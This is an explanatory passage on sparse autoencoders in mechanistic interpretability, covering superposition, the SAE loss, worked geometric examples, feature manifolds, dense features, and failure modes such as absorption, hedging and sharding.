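# Interpreting sparse autoencoders when only some features are readable and their labels are approximate

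## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, in a form people might be able to read. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their outputs. An SAE learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and expresses each internal state as a sum of a few of them. A feature (many papers say "latent") is one of these directions together with the rule for when it switches on. Interpreting a feature means describing it, for example as "text in Arabic script", and then testing how well that description predicts what the feature does.

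### Why not just read the neurons?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. Much SAE work studies the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel that holds a running total to which each layer adds its output.

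In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number in an activation vector separately, a single number, called a neuron, is a natural unit to study, but it is usually hard for people to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 such neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are an even less natural unit, because nothing in the computation singles them out. One could rotate them all, undo the rotation in the weights that read from them, and have the same model.

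The leading explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model stores a property of the text (that it is French, say, or mentions a bridge) as a direction in activation space, and that the distance along that direction gives the property's strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that the model stores many more properties than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Some of the properties' directions therefore have to overlap, so when one property is present, those that overlap with it appear to be slightly present too, an effect called interference.

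Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more properties than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five artificial properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When the properties were rare, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Properties that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear function can remove small amounts of interference. If large models do the same, each neuron contributes to many of the stored directions, and the readable units are the directions rather than the neurons.

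Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations, even without superposition.

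### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long, unknown list, the task is to find that list. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and it was studied long before it was applied to language models. Barez and colleagues trace it back through 1990s work that broke natural images into sparse components and compared them with cells in the visual cortex. Conventional methods search for the best combination of directions separately for each data point, which is too slow for the billions of activations a language model produces. An SAE instead learns an encoder that predicts the combination in one step.

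The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet is the standard one. Given an activation x, the strength of feature i is

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

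x̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and b is a constant vector. The encoder direction decides when a feature fires and the decoder direction is what the feature adds. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over a large sample of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ. The penalty uses the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty) as a substitute for the number of features with nonzero strength, because that number has zero gradient almost everywhere and so can't guide gradient-based training. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every decoder direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

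The sparsity penalty and the reconstruction term are meant to counterbalance each other. Nothing would keep the code sparse without the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if the reconstruction term were removed, the encoder could produce sparse codes that have little to do with the activation.

The L1 penalty also reduces the strengths of features that should be on. Several later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature.

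### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a plane and three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues found that this triangle is the best way to store three equally important, equally rare properties in two dimensions. The properties could be three colours, as in the two-dimensional illustration in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

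Because the three directions sum to zero, the same activation can be written in many ways. For example, (2, 0) equals 2d₁, but it also equals 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and in general (2 + t)d₁ + td₂ + td₃ for any t ≥ 0. The reconstruction error is zero for all of these, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, and it increases with t, so 2d₁ has the lowest loss.

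An encoder can find this answer with three dot products and a ReLU if each encoder direction equals its decoder direction and there are no offsets. The dot products of (2, 0) with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0. If the first two properties are both present at strength 1, the encoder returns ½, ½ and 0, which is the right pair at half the right strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the activation is the zero vector and the encoder returns 0 for each. Recovering properties from superposition works when few are present and gets worse as more are added.

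A trained SAE would not return exactly 2 in the first case either. Minimising (2 − a)² + λa gives a = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the feature fires at 1.8. TopK and JumpReLU were designed to avoid this downward push on strengths.

The example also assumes that the model used the sparsest combination. If the model had instead combined the three properties as 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, the SAE would still return 2d₁, and we couldn't detect the mistake from the activation. The dictionary can also vary. Since d₁ + d₂ points opposite to d₃, the SAE could lower its penalty by learning a fourth entry for the pair if the first two properties occurred together often enough in training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, makes the general point that the same activations can support substantively different decompositions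 when the underlying factors are correlated or hierarchical.

### Width, L0, explained variance and dead features

Four numbers describe most SAEs. Width is the number of features in the dictionary. It is normally larger than d, which makes the dictionary overcomplete. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Explained variance measures reconstruction and equals one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. The fourth is the number of dead features, which never or almost never fire over a large sample of text.

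Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens.

| Width | Share dead | Features left, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

All three autoencoders had an L0 below 300, so in the widest one fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on a typical token. All three explained at least 65% of the variance. Their features therefore miss up to 35% of it, which even perfect feature labels cannot explain.

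Another way to judge a reconstruction is to put it back into the model and see how much worse the model's predictions get. When Bricken and colleagues did this, a dictionary of 4,096 features (168 of them dead) preserved 79% of what the layer contributed to prediction, and one of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They warned against taking these percentages too literally because they expected each further gain to need more and more features.

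### What the loss leaves out

The loss has terms for reconstruction and sparsity, but none for whether a person can make sense of the result. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is only a proxy for interpretable features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a better measure and tried one based on total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed to them. They instead used a mixture of measures that included looking at the features by hand.

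Sparsity tends to make features more readable indirectly, but the effect depends on how the SAE is trained. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries tended to score lower on interpretability with 128 active features per input than with 32. A third design, trained to work at many sparsity levels at once, scored almost the same at both.

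### Reading one feature

Bricken and colleagues say a good interpretation should describe when the feature is active and how it affects later computation, and the two descriptions should be consistent. The label is a hypothesis, which a person or another language model can write from examples of text where the feature fires. A feature counts as readable if its label predicts, better than chance and on unseen text, when the feature fires or what it does.

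Their best-known case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they switched the feature off in a passage containing Arabic, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. The label is plainly right but still approximate, even though the researchers picked this feature because it was easy to analyse. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the feature were Arabic, compared with 98% of those that activated it strongly. The label also gives no indication that the feature failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature fired instead.

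### The hope of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 it was reasonable to expect that most features would be like the Arabic one, or better. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical feature in their small model was interpretable. They also conjectured that there was an idealised set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would find and smaller dictionaries would summarise. Anthropic's announcement of that work, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), presented features as a way to break neural networks into parts that people can understand. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code and deception inside a commercial model, though they cautioned that the examples they examined most closely were not representative. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still stated that sparsity encourages each active feature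 to match a specific, understandable concept.

That expectation faded in 2024 and 2025, according to a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, as features that had seemed precise turned out to be vaguer on closer inspection. The post gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

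Part of the trouble was that "we found a feature for deception" can mean several things. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four.

Researchers can directly check whether an SAE recovered a true structure only when they built that structure in themselves. In one synthetic experiment that the survey reports, with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers have no such list of true features for a language model. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

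**The label is accurate.** This means that the label correctly predicts when the feature activates. Examples of text that strongly activates the feature are only weak support for this claim. Testing the label on unseen text, both with and without the property it describes, gives better support, especially if the text includes near misses that a sloppy label would get wrong. A label can be accurate even if the first claim is false, because a person could precisely describe a feature that exists only because of how the SAE was trained.

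**The feature is part of the model's own computation.** The usual test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes, but this test can mislead even when it succeeds. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three internal coordinates and outputs the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the third accounts for the whole difference in output.

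Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. By the usual standard the experiment has found the cause, even though the third coordinate did not change. The edit copied a signal from a coordinate that doesn't affect the output into one that the model was not using. An experiment can also miss a real cause. If a model computes something by two redundant routes, removing a feature that it uses may change nothing.

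**The feature is useful for a task.** This depends on the task and on the alternatives. Removing information about a text's language improves multilingual search, but someone who wants a model to answer in Italian would strengthen that information. On one benchmark for controlling a model's output language, steering with directions computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for SAE-based directions. The two methods used different layers, so we can't attribute the gap to the dictionary alone. A feature can also be useful when the third claim is false, since an edit like the one in the three-coordinate example would still let an engineer control the output.

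## Could a feature be unreadable even if the autoencoder recovered it perfectly?

A feature could be unreadable even if an SAE found exactly the directions that a language model uses, with no reconstruction error. Training shaped those directions to predict the next token, whether or not people have words for them. A perfectly recovered feature might make sense only alongside several others, or its function might have little to do with the text that activates it. So an unreadable feature is not by itself evidence of a badly trained SAE, and a better SAE won't always make it readable, though a better label sometimes will.

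### Fixed proportions in a one-layer model

The argument is simplest for a model with one layer. After that layer, the model applies only a linear map (and a normalisation step, which the argument ignores) to produce the logits, the scores that it converts into token probabilities. A feature with strength a therefore adds a·lₖ to the logit of token k, where lₖ is a fixed number. Doubling the strength doubles the feature's contribution to every logit, so the proportions between these contributions never change.

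Write cₖ for what the rest of the model contributes to token k. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is then

P₂ / P₁ = exp(c₂ − c₁) · exp(a(l₂ − l₁))

If the rest of the model stays fixed, the logarithm of this ratio changes linearly with a, so as the feature grows, the ratio always rises, always falls or stays the same.

In a large collection of weather reports, the phrase "The temperature that day was" might always be followed by "cold", "mild" or "hot". Temperature is an ideal concept for a human reader, since one number explains how the choice of word changes. But if the odds of one word against another rose with temperature and then fell, a single feature that tracked temperature could not reproduce them. The model would need at least two features whose effects add up to the right curve. Someone who inspected one of them would find only part of the fit to that curve, such as a correction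 that applies only above a certain temperature.

The three weather words look like such a case, because "mild" becomes more likely and then less likely as the day gets warmer. In fact one feature is enough. Give the three words logits of 0, a − 1 and 2a − 4, where the constants come from the rest of the model:

| Feature strength a | cold | mild | hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
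| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The probability of "mild" falls at the end only because "hot" overtakes it. The ratio of "mild" to "cold" rises throughout, and so does the ratio of "hot" to "mild". A fourth word with a logit of 3a − 9 would become the most likely word above a = 5. More words can be added in the same way, so one feature can make each word on an ordered scale the most likely in turn, however long the scale is. The feature may not match every probability exactly, because every log ratio must be linear in a, but it gets the order right.

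The argument therefore applies only where a ratio reverses. "Pleasant" against "unpleasant" might be an example, if reports describe both freezing and scorching days as unpleasant. Even then, the model could use one feature for temperature and another for pleasantness, and people could read both. But the model might split the concept less conveniently. One feature might raise the odds of "pleasant" as the temperature rises, while another fires only above 20 °C and lowers them twice as strongly. The label "warm weather, predicts 'pleasant'" would then be true of the first feature but badly misleading about heatwaves. A label for the pair would fix that. The derivation shows that one human concept may need several features, but whether each is readable depends on how the model splits the concept.

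### A hundred features for "the"

The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied shows another effect of fixed proportions. In one of their larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. The researchers called these token-in-context features. A person would more naturally use two concepts, one for the word and one for the subject matter.

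But two separate features could only add their effects, so a "mathematics" feature would favour "denominator" over other words by the same amount whether or not the previous word was "the". A feature for the combination can add a further preference for "denominator" that neither separate feature provides. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the model uses combined features for this extra control over its predictions. The number of combined features also depends on the size of the dictionary, because larger dictionaries tend to divide general features into more specific ones.

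Most of these features are readable one at a time, and a better label often helps. One feature fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose but also fires on words like "special" and "this". Those other activations look like errors if the feature is labeled "the word 'the' in mathematics". The label "a mathematical noun phrase comes next" accounts for them and also fits the words that the feature promotes, such as "denominator".

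### What changes in deeper models

In a deep model, most features are followed by several nonlinear layers, which could turn a feature's steadily growing strength into almost any pattern of rising and falling probabilities. The fixed proportions apply only to a feature's direct path to the output. One might therefore expect a deep model to store a quantity like temperature along a single direction and later layers to do the curve-fitting.

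In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that a model represents at least one quantity along a curve rather than a single direction. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, which requires the model to track how many characters have passed since the last break. A linear fit to the activations after the first layer predicts this count very well (R² = 0.985), but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Moving the activation to a different count within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

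Gurnee and colleagues argue that a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful and that one dimension is not expressive enough. The second claim resembles the one-layer argument. Neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) start by taking linear readings of the activation. If a quantity is stored along a line, a linear reading can only rise or only fall as the quantity increases. If the model instead stores the quantity as an angle θ on a circle, at the point (cos θ, sin θ), then a reading along the direction at angle φ gives cos(θ − φ). This peaks when θ = φ, so one linear reading is enough to detect "about 40 characters". In a deeper model, the final output no longer has to only rise or only fall with a quantity stored along a line, but a similar restriction still applies wherever a later component reads the activation.

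In this study, ten of the dictionary's 10 million features cover the counting curve. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and at most counts two are active. Together, the ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. They are the curve-fitting pieces that the one-layer argument predicts, found here in a commercial model. They are also quite readable, since "fires 35 to 55 characters into a line" is a good label for the first.

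T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) searched open-weight models for features that track character position. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it found features whose strength rises and then falls with position, peaking near positions 62 and 69 in two examples. Existing labels written by a language model often sounded plausible but missed this role, which is unsurprising if the labeller saw passages of text without a character count. The role is obvious in a plot of feature strength against position, but a researcher has to think of making that plot.

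### Concepts that occupy a circle or a curve

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, a two-dimensional location feature reduces to two one-dimensional features. "Breed of dog" might reduce to one feature per breed. Points spread around a circle can't be split in either way, because each coordinate constrains the other and both are usually nonzero.

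To find such cases, they grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. The days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts like "Two days from Monday is". They then moved the activation at the day token to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

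Perfect recovery is harder to define for concepts like these. If the model represents a variable as a circle, no single direction represents that variable, and an SAE can reconstruct it accurately without having a feature for it. The features the SAE learns instead depend on its loss. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, each covering a shorter arc. An SAE could use dozens of features on the circle before adding more stopped reducing the loss.

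That could crowd out other concepts. In one of their simulations, a single common shape took up so much of a 100-million-feature dictionary that the SAE discovered only about 3 million distinct features. But they don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding features for the shape early. The circles that Engels and colleagues found do vary in this way, with stronger signals lying further out, which is some reason to think the worst case is uncommon.

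In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as temperature, colour, days and years. On average, the SAEs spread each concept's curve over many more features than the curve has dimensions, and those features overlapped a good deal. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call this dilution. For years, most of the SAEs learned some features that fire at ten-year intervals, tracking the final digit, and others that carry information about the decade.

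"Years ending in 7" would be a good label for a feature of the first kind, but it wouldn't show that the feature marks one part of a larger shape. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why steering with single features often works poorly, since strengthening one feature pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

A better label helps if it describes both the feature and its group, for example "day of the week, the part around Wednesday". Writing one requires first working out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this measure did not separate their features for colours, days and temperature, but statistics on which features fire together or exclude each other did. Their comparison used only three features per concept, and they regard grouping after training as a workaround.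 Grouping did reveal an unexpected set of features that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

It is hard to say how many features belong to curves. Bhalla and colleagues call curved structures ubiquitous, but mostly examined concepts chosen because they vary continuously. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features without choosing concepts in advance. They found few interpretable multidimensional cases and could not tell whether their method had missed others.

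### Features that are on much of the time

SAEs also learn some "dense" features, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these are training artefacts, as many researchers suspected. The test deleted the part of Gemma 2 2B's activation space that the dense features span, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Deleting the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense signal comes from the model.

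Many of these features do bookkeeping, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two densest features in SAEs for GPT-2 small were always one that activates more strongly later in the text (active on about 40% of tokens) and one that activates more strongly earlier (about 35%). Examples of text where such a feature fires have no topic in common, so they are a poor basis for a label, but plotting activation strength against position makes the right label easy to find.

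Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative strength, so the SAE needs two features to cover a line that the model uses in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the less active member of a pair always seemed uninterpretable. The natural thing to label is the whole line that the two features cover together.

Some dense features near the end of Gemma 2 2B have neither a readable trigger nor readable output words. They write mainly to directions that have little direct effect on the logits, and the tokens they promote are mostly junk. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these features, the model's predictions became less spread out. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the normalisation step before the output, so the pair seems to adjust the model's confidence through that step. "Adjusts how confident the prediction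 is" is a reasonable label, but reading example text would not have produced it.

The hardest cases are features that stay on through long passages and seem to track whatever the text is currently about. In one document, a pair of these features separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

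No fixed topic would correctly label these features. A label such as "which of the current topics is active" might be correct, but a reader could not learn the topic of a new text from it. The features could also stand for some general property that is hard to name.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features, or arbitrary axes within a space that the model uses. If they are right, the autoencoder did not recover the model's features perfectly in those cases, and better labels would not fix that.

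### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took this idea furthest by reading features from the weights instead of from example text. They compared each encoder direction with the model's input tokens to see which tokens would activate the feature, and each decoder direction with the output tokens to see which ones the feature promotes. They also multiplied each decoder direction by the weights of the next attention layer. This indicates whether an active feature changes where its position attends (through the query) or how strongly later positions attend to that position (through the key).

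Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar to each other in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Judged by output tokens, about 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These figures don't estimate how many features people can read, because each cutoff was the median for one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. A clean feature for sarcasm might also fail because no small set of tokens expresses it.

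In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in early layers passed on output tokens, but many passed on input tokens. By the final layer, more than half passed on output tokens. A labeller who looks only at input tokens or only at output tokens will therefore wrongly judge a large share of that model's features unreadable.

The attention results are the strongest evidence that some features have effects that aren't apparent from what activates them. Liu and Deng selected features whose weights suggested a sharply focused query and removed them one at a time. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for comparison features that fired at the same position. For features that attract attention as keys, the ratio was between 9 and 37. In Gemma, features that failed the token test tended to have larger roles in attention, although the two groups overlapped a lot. In the early layers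 of Llama, features that passed the test on input tokens could have the larger roles.

A feature can therefore have a readable trigger and still have an effect that its label omits. A better label would include the effect, as in "fires on an opening bracket and makes this position attend to the matching function name" (an invented example). Such a label is hard to write because the effect depends on which other features the attention head matches with this one, and those features need labels too.

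## How does sparsity training blur features that would otherwise be readable?

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, and a readable dictionary doesn't always achieve the lowest loss. The loss can fall when a feature fails to activate in some of the cases its label covers, or when it mixes in part of a related concept. This can happen even if the model represents every concept along its own separate direction.

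### Why a feature for the letter S might skip snakes

Suppose a model stores "starts with S" as a direction s and "snake" as a direction n, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The word "snake" starts with S, so its activation is s + n. Other S-words have the activation s, if we ignore everything else about them.

Suppose the activation on "snake" is s + n, where s is the "starts with S" direction, n is the snake direction, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. A readable dictionary would have one feature for each direction, and both would fire at strength 1 on "snake", for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single merged feature with decoder direction (s + n)/√2 could write s + n by firing at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ if the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "snake". Giving the "starts with S" feature an encoder direction of s − n prevents it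 from firing there, because the dot product of s − n with s + n is 0. Its dot product with s is 1, so the feature still fires on "sun" and "seven".

Training can reach this solution gradually. Let the general feature have the encoder direction s − δn, and let the specific feature write n + δs. The reconstruction is perfect for any δ between 0 and 1, and the penalty on "snake" is λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which falls all the way:

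| δ | Strength of "starts with S" on "snake" | Penalty on "snake" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2λ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62λ |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41λ |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave a similar proof and named the effect feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire in certain cases because a more specific feature fires in its place. They also trained a small SAE on four artificial concepts, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one fired. The effect was weaker when the specific concept appeared on its own 5% of the time, with the general feature firing at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present.

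Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. In one of the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the model's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount along that direction.

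Switching off feature 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers deleted the S direction from feature 1085, switching the feature off had little effect. Both obvious labels are therefore misleading, because "starts with S" is wrong about "short" and "the word 'short'" omits the spelling information that feature 1085 carries. The Arabic-script feature that stayed silent on some instances of "al-" may be an earlier example of the same thing.

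Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the general feature didn't fire at all and one other feature clearly dominated. Relaxing the sparsity only partly helps. In the Gemma SAEs with a low L0, first-letter features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while in those with a high L0 they missed fewer but fired on the wrong words more often. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

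### Splitting and combining

A wide dictionary may have room for a separate feature for every common case of a general concept. It can then have features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This is called feature splitting. It is fairly harmless when the parts are easy to recognise. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L", and anyone who wants "starts with L" can use both. Splitting is more harmful if the model uses the general concept, because no single feature represents it.

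The same saving can also make an SAE combine independent concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination, so only one fires. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles, this lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, as it did for snakes. The SAE with four artificial concepts avoided this because it had only four features, with none to spare for combinations.

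"Blue square" is a perfectly readable label. It is misleading only about the model, which in this example has no such unit.

### Hedging: what happens when the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both concepts. In a narrower dictionary, a feature that tracks one concept also picks up part of a correlated concept that has no feature of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. The reconstruction term of the loss causes it, rather than the sparsity penalty.

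Return to the snakes, but suppose that the SAE has only one feature, which uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder. Say that 30% of inputs are ordinary S-words and 10% are "snake", the proportions in one of the paper's toy calculations. A pure "starts with S" feature rebuilds the ordinary words perfectly but misses n on every snake, for an average squared error of 0.1. Now tilt the feature's direction about 17 degrees towards n:

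| | Error on an ordinary S-word | Error on "snake" | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure feature | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Tilted feature | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so the tilted feature has the lower loss. It still fires on exactly the S-words, so its label would pass a simple test of when it fires. But it now adds a little of the "snake" direction to the reconstruction of every S-word, and steering with it would add some of that direction too.

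A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't correct the tilt, because the tilted feature fires no more often than the pure one. The tilt can also occur when the two concepts don't form a hierarchy. In the toy experiments, when two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature for one included a negative amount of the other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones. If an old feature had been carrying part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept gets its own feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer than for larger ones, but it was still above the random baseline at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case they added a single feature, which fired on links to style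 sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most was for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

### Sharding: one direction, several triggers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe another pattern, called sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in gendered language and another for colour in a particular grammatical role, but none for colour in general. Only one fires at a time, so the code stays sparse. They suggest that training penalties against dead features may encourage sharding, since every shard gets some use.

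Their main example comes from an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on the small model Pythia-160M. Feature 41902 fires on the definite article, "the". Feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In their sample the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, with only 7 occasions in common. The encoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.21, while the decoder directions have one of 0.74. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

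Zhang and Wang compared the two features' effects by adding equal amounts of each decoder direction to the model at positions where neither feature was active. Over 18 prompts, the first direction raised the logit of a chosen next word, "aim", by 0.56 on average, and the second raised it by 0.61. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

This shows that the features play similar roles, but not that they should be one feature. A cosine similarity of 0.74 means the directions are about 42 degrees apart, and articles and possessives are different. Both signal that a noun is coming, and the shared part of the directions may represent only that. Either way, someone who labelled the features by what activates them would write "definite article" and "possessive" and might never notice the overlap.

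Sharding accounts for only some near-duplicates. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired mostly at different positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, which is compatible with absorption. Near-duplicates were more common among the features that contribute most to the total activation.

### Is there a right dictionary width?

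Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but gives training more opportunities for absorption, splitting and combining. Zhang and Wang describe the choice of width in terms of an ideal number of concepts for each layer. An SAE with fewer features than that must leave concepts out or put several into one feature, while an SAE with more must have dead features or use several for the same concept.

That framing assumes that a layer has a definite number of concepts. Leask and colleagues tested a version of this assumption by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every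 combination would take too long, so they used a cosine similarity of 0.7 between decoder directions as a rough dividing line between the two kinds of feature.

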